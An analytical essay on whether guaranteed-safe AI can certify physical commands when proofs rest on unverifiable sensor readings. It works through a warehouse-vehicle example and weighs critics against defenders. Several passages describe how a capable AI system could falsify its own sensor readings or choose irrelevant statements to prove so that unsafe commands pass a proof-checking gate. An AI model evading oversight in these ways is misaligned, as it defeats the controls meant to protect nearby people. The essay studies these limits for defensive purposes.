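# Whether unverifiable perception undermines guaranteed-safe AI for physical action

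## How a certified command depends on sensor readings

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. An AI system's output takes effect only if a verifier confirms a proof that it meets a formal statement of what is acceptable. The proposals cover both software and machines, but commands to a machine such as a vehicle, a robot arm or a DNA synthesiser raise a particular difficulty. Whether such a command is safe depends on where things are, which a computer can learn only through sensors, so the proof takes sensor readings as premises. Critics hold that this defeats the guarantee, especially if a capable AI system can influence the readings. Defenders reply that the assumptions are at least explicit, and the two sides disagree about whether what remains should be called a "guarantee".

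### Three parts and a gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change the world. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI system or one of its outputs satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The verifier therefore checks the output only against a model of the warehouse.

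The definition also calls for a world model that covers every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. Such a cautious model is called a sound over-approximation, because it allows more behaviour than the real system can show. If a vehicle can brake at 2.5 m/s² but is modelled as braking at only 2 m/s², whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Similarly, nobody has to predict where a worker will walk if the model includes every path the worker could take and the proof holds for all of them.

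*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, extends proof-carrying code from programs to devices. Proof-carrying code is George Necula's idea from the 1990s that a program should arrive with a safety proof, which the recipient checks before running it. In a "provable contract", secure hardware checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action goes ahead, so a drone will not fly and a DNA synthesiser will not run without a proof of safety. Omohundro later stated the rule in *Regulating AGI*: the AI system proposes an action together with a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. A device that works this way is a proof-gated actuator, and the proof it requires is a certificate.

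Proof-based safety is attractive because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Finding one may take an enormous search, but checking is mechanical, and the program that does it can be tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal proof language, that runs to 300 lines of Python, and Omohundro's essay cites one of 708 lines. A person can read either in full. Even an opaque or hostile AI system cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker on secure hardware. That seems right, but it is a claim about theorems, not about physical settings such as a warehouse.

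### One command, step by step

Take a driverless vehicle travelling down a warehouse aisle at v = 2 m/s towards a stack of pallets. Its reaction time r, from a change in the aisle to the moment the brakes bite, is 0.5 s, and its brakes slow it at b = 2 m/s². It covers v·r while it reacts and v²/(2b) while it brakes, so the rule is that it may move only if the measured clear distance is at least

v·r + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 m.

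*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves rules of this kind with a theorem prover. It shows that a broad class of controllers keeps a robot from hitting stationary obstacles and, under stronger conditions, from hitting moving obstacles while the robot itself is moving. The proofs leave reaction time and braking power as symbols, so a warehouse can put in its own numbers. The 2.0 m covers only stationary obstacles, such as pallets, which are enough for this example. The rule would need another 2.4 m for a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the default walking speed in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of robots that share a workspace with people.

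One cycle of control then goes like this.

1. The physical state is a pallet at some true distance ahead. No component of the system has direct access to that distance.
2. A laser rangefinder sends out a pulse, times the echo and returns a reading of 2.0 m. This is the sensor boundary, the point at which a physical state becomes data. Beyond it the proof has only the data.
3. Software merges this reading with others, such as wheel speed, into a state estimate: speed 2.0 m/s, clear distance 2.0 m.
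4. The AI system proposes a command, for instance to hold 2 m/s for the next interval.
5. The AI system, or a separate prover, writes the certificate. It derives from the state estimate and the stopping formula that the vehicle can still stop short of the pallet.
6. Secure hardware at the motor controller checks the certificate.
7. If the certificate is valid, the vehicle moves as proposed. Otherwise the hardware withholds the command and the vehicle stops.

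Two details of steps 5 and 6 are easy to get wrong, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) handles both in a recent design for software agents that make payments and bookings. First, the gatekeeper has to form the statement that needs proof, because an AI system that could choose the statement could prove something true but irrelevant. Second, conditions change while the proof is being found and checked, so the gatekeeper accepts only a proof that still holds after a stated number of further control steps. The vehicle travels 20 cm in every tenth of a second between echo and motion, and the half second of reaction time has to cover that delay.

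The nearest precedent in vehicle engineering is *Certified Control* (2021), in which a monitor checks each proposed action without any perception of its own. The main driving software sends the monitor a certificate made of sensor readings that support the action. The sensor units sign their readings cryptographically, so the driving software can select readings but cannot forge them. The trusted base, meaning the components that must work properly for the safety argument to hold, still includes the sensors and actuators but no longer includes the complicated perception software.

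At step 6, the hardware has confirmed that 1.0 + 1.0 is 2.0, that a reading of 2.0 m meets a requirement of 2.0 m, and that the conclusion follows by valid rules. It has not checked whether the 2.0 m reading from step 2 is accurate. Suppose the rangefinder reads half a metre too long, so that the pallet is really 1.5 m away. The certificate is identical to the one an accurate reading would have produced, and every line of the proof is still correct. But even if the vehicle begins an emergency stop at that instant, it travels 1.0 m while reacting, has 0.5 m left for braking, and hits the pallet at about 1.4 m/s.

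### The guarantee as a conditional

Engineers account for sensor error in their safety rules. The distance formula in *Safe physical HRI* has one term for the measurement tolerance of the sensor that locates the person, another for the uncertainty in the robot's own position, and a third for how far a part of the body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Mitsch and colleagues account for error in logic by letting a position sensor return any value within an error range and proving safety for every value in that range.

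For the vehicle, let d be the true clear distance, m the measured one and e the stated limit on the error. The guarantee is then a conditional:

- if d lies within e of m,
- and the world model is sound, so that the vehicle really does stop within v·r + v²/(2b),
- and m − e is at least v·r + v²/(2b),
- then the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle.

The hardware checks the inequality in the third line and the logic that leads to the fourth, but it accepts the first two lines without checking them. The original rule, which compares m itself with 2.0 metres, is the special case where e is zero.

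If e is 10 cm, a reading of 2.0 m fits any true distance from 1.9 to 2.1 m. The physical states that could have produced the readings are called the compatible states, and a command must be safe in all of them. The original command is unsafe at 1.9 m, so the hardware refuses it. The AI system can then propose a slower command of 1.93 m/s, which passes because its stopping distance is just under 1.9 m. The speed reading also has an error. If the true speed may be 0.1 m/s above the reading, the distance required for the original command rises from 2.0 m to 2.15 m before adding e. These margins reduce throughput, and an e large enough to cover every conceivable error would prevent the vehicle from moving.

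Ciliberto and colleagues treat the general case. Their gatekeeper holds a record of the system, and the same record may fit several different worlds. A valid proof ensures that the record stays within the rules. To conclude that the world is also safe, they need two more assumptions, fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the record remains true of the world as events unfold. Adequacy means that any world truly described by a rule-abiding record is safe. Given both, along with four assumptions about the checker, the tool models and the control loop, they prove that the world stays safe at every instant while the contract runs, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. In the vehicle's case, adequacy is simple arithmetic, since if d is within e of m, and m − e is at least 2.0 m, then d is at least 2.0 m. Fidelity is the claim that d is within e of m, now and at every later moment.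 No proof about the record can establish this because, as they put it, a proof relates a system to a model, not the model to the world. Mitsch and colleagues concede the same about their own method, which can show that a model has no bugs but not that it is realistic.

Sensors are not always the weakest premise. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) considers a robot near a person when the reaction time has grown by 60 ms, braking has weakened to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing uncertainty has grown by 10 cm. The required separation rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, so a measured 2.0 m is about 0.86 m too short. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the rise and sensing for only 0.10 m. With the same weak brakes, the warehouse vehicle would need 2.67 m instead of 2.0 m. However, a maintenance crew can test brakes with a tape measure, whereas checking a range reading while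 the vehicle is moving requires another sensor.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest how to discount a guarantee for doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. A vehicle that checks ten commands a second checks 36,000 in an hour, so if p is one in a million, the lower bound is about 96.5% for that hour. The actual probability would be higher, since most errors would cause no collision. Even so, the bound is worryingly low for a machine that works near people, and p has to be estimated outside the proof.

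### Four ways a reading can be wrong

The premise that d lies within e of m can fail because of noise, a fault, or interference, either by an outsider or by the AI system that the gate is meant to govern. These cases differ in how much anyone can know about the error beforehand.

Noise is the random scatter of a healthy sensor. When the rangefinder is pointed at a pallet 2 m away, it returns 2.01 m, then 1.98 m, then 2.00 m. The manufacturer can measure this scatter, and e is meant to cover it, although for bell-shaped noise any finite e holds only with some probability. Noise also doesn't depend on the command, unless something selects among the readings. If the scatter is 5 cm (one standard deviation) and the readings are independent, the longest of twenty is on average about 9 cm too long. In a design like *Certified Control*, the untrusted software selects the readings, so the checker's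 rules have to allow for this even when every signature is genuine.

A fault can produce an error of any size. Dust can cover the lens, a knock can bend the mounting, or the output can freeze so that the rangefinder keeps returning 2.0 m while the pallet gets closer. A value of e chosen to cover sensor noise will not cover such errors. But faults occur independently of what the AI system is about to propose, so records from thousands of similar units give some idea of how often to expect them.

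Those records lose most of their value against an outside saboteur, who chooses the moment and direction of the error. Sensor tampering is any action that makes sensors report a state other than the true one, and it need not involve touching the sensor. Someone could hang a mirror in the aisle or alter the data stream, which is the danger that Tegmark and Omohundro raise about a single video camera. Signatures help against the second attack. Omohundro mentions cameras, already on sale, that sign their images, and a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the image since the camera took it. But the camera would also put a valid signature on an image that is misleading because of the mirror. Tegmark and Omohundro, who invented the provable contract, list "provably valid sensors" among their open challenge problems, so they do not claim to have established this premise.

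In the last case, the AI system itself causes the false reading. It has the specification, writes the certificate and picks the command, so it could work out exactly which false reading would let which command through, while an outsider mostly has to guess. The system might act on the scene, the sensor or the software that interprets the sensor's readings. Ciliberto and colleagues address this through isolation. Their guarantee holds for every agent, including hostile ones, provided that the agent can affect the world only through the gate. An agent with another route could change the world without changing the record, and fidelity would then fail, whatever the proofs establish. For an agent that books hotels, a sandbox without a network connection comes close to meeting the condition. A vehicle is harder to isolate from its own sensors, because every certified movement also changes where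 the rangefinder points and what stands in front of it.

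## The critics' case: a proof about readings is not a proof about the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI focus on the two premises that the hardware does not check: the limit on sensor error and the soundness of the world model. One of the most detailed critiques is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees about the physical behaviour of AI systems in the near future, though he expects it to keep making cars and drones safer.

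### What the engineers proved about the Mars lander

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software of the lander that set the Perseverance rover down on Mars in 2021. As Dickson describes it, the tool guaranteed that the onboard programs would not fail because of their own bugs. It did not guarantee that the physical landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit or a bad transistor would not stop the computer. The landing succeeded, so the example shows only how little the proof covered. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total failure risk of Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed, to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

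The example illustrates a general claim that proofs apply to systems of symbols. To prove something about a landing, someone must first write equations for the atmosphere and the spacecraft, and only measurement can show whether those equations fit Mars. Dickson adds that makers of driverless cars have the money and every reason to prove that their cars won't crash, yet no car comes with such a proof. This is good evidence that the proofs are hard to get, but not that they are impossible. Mitsch and colleagues did prove that a robot avoids collisions, but their theorem applies to a model of the robot.

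Some people who work on formal methods agree. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty (2025) writes that a program can go wrong either because it does not meet its specification or because the specification is wrong about the world. A proof rules out the first problem but not the second, the "world-spec gap". Dougherty therefore treats formal verification as one of several imperfect layers of defence. He also reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap than rely on layers.

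### Missing data and unidentified machines

To predict what a machine will do to its surroundings, a prover needs data on their initial state. Dickson notes that Dalrymple and colleagues raise this only in a footnote, although gathering such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a formal model. His example is the effect of a new virus on a human body. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same resolution would take up about a million times as much, and a model of the infection would need the rest of the body too.

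That example assumes a model that predicts exactly what will happen. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's defenders, replies that a sound over-approximation needs only limits on what can happen. But somebody still has to supply those limits. The warehouse vehicle's stopping distance depends on its braking rate b, which depends on the floor, and a rangefinder does not measure grip. If a patch of spilt oil reduces b from 2 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.0 + 4.0 = 5.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. The site manager can assume b = 0.5 everywhere and accept much slower traffic, or assume b = 2 and rely on people to mop up oil. Either way, the certificate depends on a value of b that nobody measured when the command was given.

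Even with good data and a correct proof, a buyer has to check that the delivered machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson asks how the owner of a supposedly safe DNA synthesiser would rule out a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. The owner would need the full design documents and would have to take the machine apart, perhaps down to its smallest components, and this access creates security risks of its own. He concludes that proofs about physical machines are worth little without continual inspection. This weakens one attraction of the approach, that anyone can check a proof without trusting its supplier.

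Signed readings only partly help with this, because a signature does not show where the sensor is mounted on the vehicle. If a technician remounts the rangefinder half a metre further back and nobody updates the software, every reading will still carry a valid signature but overstate the clear distance by half a metre.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. Every kind of formal method has trouble with the gaps between one level and the next. In his view, a world model only moves the problem of showing that an AI system is safe, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model matches reality closely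 enough. He would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking in each case why it would or would not happen.

How much this matters depends on where the problem moves to. For the vehicle, moving it is progress, because whether a rangefinder is accurate to 10 cm is a far narrower question than whether an AI system will drive safely, and a technician can begin to test it with a tape measure. For the DNA synthesiser, it is hardly any progress, because whether a sequence is harmless to humans is as hard to determine inside a world model as outside it. Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding that answer to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

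He also objects that a neural network has far too many weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for verification tools to handle. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a proof-gated actuator, because the certificate covers the proposed command, not the network that proposed it. But if the vehicle relies on a camera, the safety argument does depend on a neural network.

### Why a camera is harder than a thermometer

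Temperature is defined independently of thermometers. An engineer can put a thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and record the error. A laser rangefinder is nearly as simple. It multiplies half the echo time by the speed of light, so a reading of 2.0 m corresponds to an echo after about 13.3 nanoseconds, and an error of 10 cm to a timing error of about 0.67 nanoseconds. For both instruments, "correct to within e" is a precise statement that a test can refute.

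To prove that a neural network reports a pedestrian in every camera image that contains one, we would need a formal description of the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has such a description. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues make this point in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016, later revised) about an automatic emergency brake whose camera must tell vehicles and pedestrians from other objects. Proving the system correct in the usual sense of formal methods would require a formal definition of each type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A hand-written detector would have the same problem, because there would still be no definition to check it against.

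*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding one. That definition is easy to write, but it describes people and roads, and the network receives an array of numbers. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. According to *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems, very few of these images make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. It argues that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the problem of the safe driverless car. The proof needs a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and that definition is therefore as hard to write as a perfect detector.

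Safety engineers usually deal with this by assuming that the missing definition exists. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that perception components are safe, treats the task as a function T that assigns the true answer to every input, and the real component as a function C that approximates T. This is a sensible way to talk about error rates, but a proof that C(x) = T(x) for every image x would require an explicit definition of T. In practice, people know T only through the labels they have put on a finite set of images.

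*CAMUS* offers a simulator as a substitute. The simulator draws each pedestrian from known settings, so the correct answer for each image is known, and a prover could in principle show that the network is right on every image the simulator can draw. But the theorem would cover only people as the simulator draws them, which might not include a worker crouching behind a trolley with a box on one shoulder.

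Engineers prove large systems safe one component at a time, and each proof assumes what was proved about the previous component. Seshia and colleagues point out that this requires a specification for every component. Without one for perception, the proof about the planner rests on an assumption that no other proof can establish.

One option is to write rules that never mention pedestrians. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system, and "keep clear of anything ahead" is such a rule. This rule suits a rangefinder, but it makes the vehicle slower. If the vehicle cannot tell a person from a pallet, it has to leave the extra 2.4 m needed for a walking person whenever it approaches an obstacle. With only 2.0 m clear, it has to slow to 0.8 m/s.

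Safety specifications can have the same defect as specifications for perception. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any formal specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. A rule about clear distance also avoids this difficulty, but it covers only collisions.

### One reading, two states

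More generally, suppose a command u is safe in one physical state, s₁, and unsafe in another, s₂, but both states produce the same reading y. A gate that decides on readings alone must give the same answer in both. If it permits u, it permits an unsafe command whenever the true state is s₂, and if it refuses u, it refuses a safe one whenever the true state is s₁.

In s₁, the aisle ahead of the vehicle is clear for 6 m, up to a stack of pallets. In s₂, somebody has left a sheet of clear glass standing 1.5 m ahead. Most of the laser pulse passes through the glass, so the rangefinder returns 6.0 m in both cases. The proposed command is to hold 2 m/s, which requires 2.0 m of clear aisle.

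| The gate's answer to a reading of 6.0 m | Aisle clear for 6 m | Glass at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Permit 2 m/s | The vehicle drives on safely | The vehicle hits the glass |
| Refuse 2 m/s | The vehicle stops for nothing | The refusal is correct |

A better prover would not change this table, because the certificate is the same for s₁ and s₂. Giving the gate a memory would not change it either, because y would then stand for the whole record of readings, and the argument would apply to any two histories that produce the same record. Randomizing the decision does not help, because a gate that permits u with probability p on reading y will permit the unsafe command with probability p and refuse the safe one with probability 1 − p, and these two error probabilities always add up to 1.

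A gate is guaranteed never to permit an unsafe command if and only if it refuses every command that would be unsafe in at least one state compatible with the readings. This assumes that refusing is safe, which is true for a parked vehicle but not for every drone in flight.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases are complex enough, and recommends that each case come with its own proof. Because of this limit, a gate that refuses whatever it cannot certify will block some safe commands, but the limit does not cause it to let unsafe ones through. The glass sheet is a different and worse problem, because the vehicle crashes even though the gate has a flawless certificate.

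### Which states count as compatible

The size of C(y) depends on the assumptions we make. If the rangefinder may be wrong in any way, every state is compatible with every reading, and the vehicle never moves. Assuming that nobody leaves glass in the aisles removes s₂ from C(y), and assuming that the error is at most 10 cm removes the pallet at 1.5 m that reads as 2.0 m. Both assumptions are claims about the warehouse, and the gate cannot confirm either from y.

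In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) studied how engineers state such assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. They extracted 423 assumptions and gave each one or more type labels. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance.

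Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. One exception in their sample proves safety only if no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in any run of a given length. The 8.5% may understate the true share, because some papers fold perception into a larger abstract model and the survey left out security research, where one would expect assumptions about tampering. The papers do not propose guaranteed-safe AI, but anyone building a proof-gated vehicle would borrow from them, and they are weakest on the premise that the critics attack. Defenders say that their approach makes assumptions explicit, which on this evidence would be a change from normal practice.

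### What the argument leaves open

It does not follow from any of this that no useful bound exists. Let A be the list of assumptions, and let the gate permit only those commands that are safe in every state compatible with the readings under A. A permitted command can then be unsafe only if A is false, so

probability of permitting an unsafe command ≤ probability that A is false.

Suppose the only doubtful assumption is the one about glass, and inspections find glass in the aisle on one trip in 10,000. The vehicle will then hit glass on at most about one trip in 10,000. No proof can supply that frequency, and relying on it assumes that future trips will resemble the inspected ones. That assumption is hard to defend if the AI system can influence its own sensors, but the frequency is still well worth knowing for an ordinary warehouse.

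Error can also be bounded when a sensor is noisy, because its readings from two different states usually overlap only in part. Suppose a rangefinder's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a gate must use them to tell a pallet at 1.9 m from one at 2.0 m. With the best cut-off, halfway at 1.95 m, a single reading gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time in each direction. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation and reduces each error rate to about 2.3%. More readings would reduce it further, but no number of them would reveal the glass.

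Dickson would accept figures like these as estimates but objects to calling them guarantees, because he thinks the difference matters in practice. An estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is of much less interest than a guarantee that it never will. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) responds to the same difficulty more constructively, by proposing to prove limits on the probability of harm. Formal guarantees for robots and vehicles depend on explicit assumptions, which often fail because the real environment differs from the model. I would accept estimates for the warehouse vehicle, since its owner can survive a collision with a pallet and learn from it. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a pathogen, where one failure may be too many.

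Hatfield-Dodds later raised another difficulty with the word "guarantee". Defenders commonly plan to add a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler controller when the two diverge. In a comment on one such plan, he called monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The remark is decisive against an unconditional guarantee but much weaker against a conditional one, because the monitor can look for signs that the conditions have failed. Seshia and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to prove such systems unconditionally safe, so they want methods for tolerating faults at run time.

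But the argument against the gate also applies to a monitor that uses the same sensors. With glass in the aisle, the model predicts that the 6.0 m reading will fall to 5.8 m after 0.1 seconds and to 5.6 m after 0.2 seconds. The rangefinder returns those readings, and the monitor detects nothing wrong until the vehicle reaches the glass.

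## The defenders' case: a guarantee with stated assumptions is still worth having

Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, grants that any guarantee is about a model of the world and that no model matches the world perfectly. Omohundro told Dickson that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. But both deny that these points make the guarantee worthless.

### A model can be right without being exact

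Ammann's main reply is that a world model has to be sound, not exact. In formal methods, a model is sound if all its claims are true, and complete if everything true follows from them. Safety requires only soundness. Suppose a model's only claim about a tank of liquid is that the liquid stays below 50 degrees. The claim is true at both 20 and 49 degrees, so nobody has to know the exact temperature. If the liquid is dangerous only above 60 degrees, that claim is enough for a safety proof.

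A model can represent an uncertain quantity by assigning probabilities to its possible values, or by listing those values without probabilities. Computer scientists call the second approach nondeterminism, and it requires a proof to hold for every value on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Such a model must still assume a top speed for the warehouse worker, and the proof doesn't cover a worker who runs faster.

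Ammann applies the idea to Dickson's hardest example, the effect of a new virus on a human body. She argues that researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. They would model every pairing of a protein that the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, each within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is beyond present technology.

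This makes the problem much smaller, but it also shows how easily a model that looks cautious can be unsound. Herpes simplex needs several of its surface proteins acting together to enter a cell, so a test that considers one viral protein at a time could wrongly pass the virus. Only experiments would reveal that the test had left out how the proteins act together.

Soundness is also easy to achieve in a useless form. "Below 5,000 degrees" is true of any tank, safe or not. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. He seems too pessimistic about the warehouse vehicle, since allowing for a 10 cm error only slows it from 2 m/s to 1.93 m/s. Ammann's evidence for messier settings is thinner. She cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers had trouble modelling the soft rubber of the bat until they represented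 it with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners but none of the advanced players. This shows that a simple model can be accurate enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that such a model can be sound, because the springs came with no certified limit on their error, as Ammann acknowledges.

### Every method assumes something

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and that a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. Testing rests on such beliefs too. If a car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, the maker may conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. This assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but they could change if human drivers got used to the cars and drove more aggressively around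 them. Even if conditions stay the same, the inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather rely on tests, but a weaker one to Dickson, who objects to calling an estimate a guarantee and doesn't claim to have a guarantee of his own. It also doesn't follow that all assumptions are equally doubtful.

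Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system could hardly be a serious danger unless it could carry out complicated plans reliably. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A system planning an attack needs a model that is accurate for the course of action it has chosen, while a safety proof needs one that also covers every other course of action. The attacking system's model might also be impossible for people to audit.

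### Does listing a premise make it true?

Writing a premise down does not make it more likely to be true. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's certificate rests on five premises: the rangefinder is accurate to 10 cm, it is mounted in the position specified in the software, the reaction time is at most 0.5 s, the braking deceleration is at least 2 m/s², and there is no glass in the aisle. If each premise is false on one trip in 10,000, then at most five trips in 10,000 involve a false premise, whether or not anyone has listed the premises.

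But people can act on a list of assumptions. A manager who reads it can send someone to look for glass, and if this makes glass ten times rarer, the bound falls to 4.1 trips in 10,000. An insurer can reject the figure for the brakes and ask for a test. Dalrymple and colleagues point to industries in which developers must state every premise behind their risk figures and a regulator can challenge any of them. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), expects this kind of review to matter more as AI takes over proving, because trust will then depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants people to focus their audits there.

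A list helps only with the premises on it, though. Engineers can't list "no glass" as a premise until somebody has thought of glass, and the bound of five in 10,000 leaves out the risk from any premise beyond the five listed. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that accurate sensing is the sort of premise engineers leave unstated.

Explicitness also depends on the kind of world model. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that world models learned from data often leave operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty outside the model. A developer who used such a model would lose much of the advantage that the defenders claim. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to agree, since they rank a black-box simulator only one step above having no world model at all. Zou adds that a vehicle approved under certain assumptions has to keep checking on the road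 whether they still hold, so a list drawn up at the design stage is not enough.

Defenders have three technical replies to the worry about sensors. Designers can have several sensors measure the same thing, so that one fault is not enough to mislead the gate. They can establish in advance a bound on the perception system's error under stated conditions. And they can add a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the readings stop matching the model.

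### Omohundro's reply to Dickson

Dickson takes the scarcity of proofs about physical products as a sign that they are very hard to get. Omohundro accepts this as some evidence but expects proofs to become more common, because more capable attackers will make them necessary and AI systems will make them easier to produce. He reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, but better theorem proving would still not reveal the sheet of glass.

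His point about design is more relevant here. Engineers only have to verify machines they have designed to be verifiable, not every possible machine. A warehouse owner can apply the same idea to the building by laying a floor of known grip and banning glass from the aisles. That is far easier than proving a vehicle is safe on any floor, although someone still has to enforce the ban.

Omohundro also disputes Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience. They hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. One reader objected that nobody can use those laws to calculate even how water freezes, and that engineers instead rely on approximations fitted to experiments.

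Omohundro answered a related objection, that complex systems are hard to predict, by arguing that a proof does not always need a simulation. A weight on a spring obeys m·a = −k·x, where a is its acceleration and x its distance from the resting point, so its total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. If a 1 kg weight on a spring of stiffness k = 100 N/m is released 10 cm from its resting point, its energy is 0.5 joules, and it can never move faster than 1 m/s, however long it keeps moving.

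This shows how a short proof can cover an unlimited future. But the 0.5 joules came from a measurement of 10 cm. If the weight was really 12 cm out, its top speed is 1.2 m/s, and the proof's limit is too low. This is why the proof needs data on the initial state, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in their footnote.

### A "provably safe" car

David Manheim, another defender, tried to show that the approach can work for one physical machine, a driverless car. He starts with a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software failures. Engineers then estimate the sensors' failure rates from tests and redundancy. An unverified AI system may do the driving as long as a simple verified program blocks any command that breaks a set of driving rules, which would in effect give the car a proof-gated actuator.

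The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal account of what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. Near a pedestrian, for example, the car must be able to accelerate throughout its response time, then brake, and still stay at least 50 cm from the person. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and could speed up at 1 m/s² during its half second of reaction time. It would cover 1.125 m and reach 2.5 m/s, then need another 1.56 m to stop. With the extra 50 cm, it must keep about 3.2 m from a stationary person, compared with 2.0 m from a pallet under the simpler rule. The formula applies to the true distance, but the car has only a measurement of it.

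Manheim acknowledged this premise. He originally wrote that if everyone on the road follows the rules, these cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A reader called that plainly false. A car might overestimate its braking on a slippery road. Its software might misread the layout of the road even if every sensor is accurate. Real pedestrians also do not follow the rules assumed in the proof.

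Manheim replied that ordinary engineering analysis deals with slippery roads and that the rules do cover pedestrians. But he changed "have" a crash to "cause" a crash, and he added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. He also said a low probability of causing a crash would remain.

The exchange is good evidence for both sides. Because Manheim had stated his claim precisely, a stranger could find the missing premises and he could repair it, which is the benefit defenders expect from stating assumptions explicitly. But his first list of premises was far too short, even though he is a careful author and was writing about the limits of proof, so there is little reason to think the longer list is complete.

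The change from "have" to "cause" also weakens the claim considerably, because it now concerns blame rather than injury. Manheim argues in defense that if "safe" meant no harm could happen around a system, only an AI dictator who controlled everything would qualify. That is reasonable for traffic, where we call people safe drivers even though somebody else may run into them. After the release of a pathogen, however, it would help little to know that the system was not to blame, and Manheim accepts that more capable systems need much stronger guarantees.

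He treats attacks on perception the same way. If a vandal hides a stop sign, we do not blame the driver who misses it, and the law can punish the vandal. This answer works only if there is an outsider to blame.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a deeper difficulty in reply to Manheim. Safety engineers are good at combining the known failure rates of parts such as brakes, but a perception system must also report how uncertain it is so that the controller can be cautious. Dietterich considers this problem solved for ordinary variation in familiar scenes. But he thinks no guarantee is possible for objects unlike anything the system has encountered before, and concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

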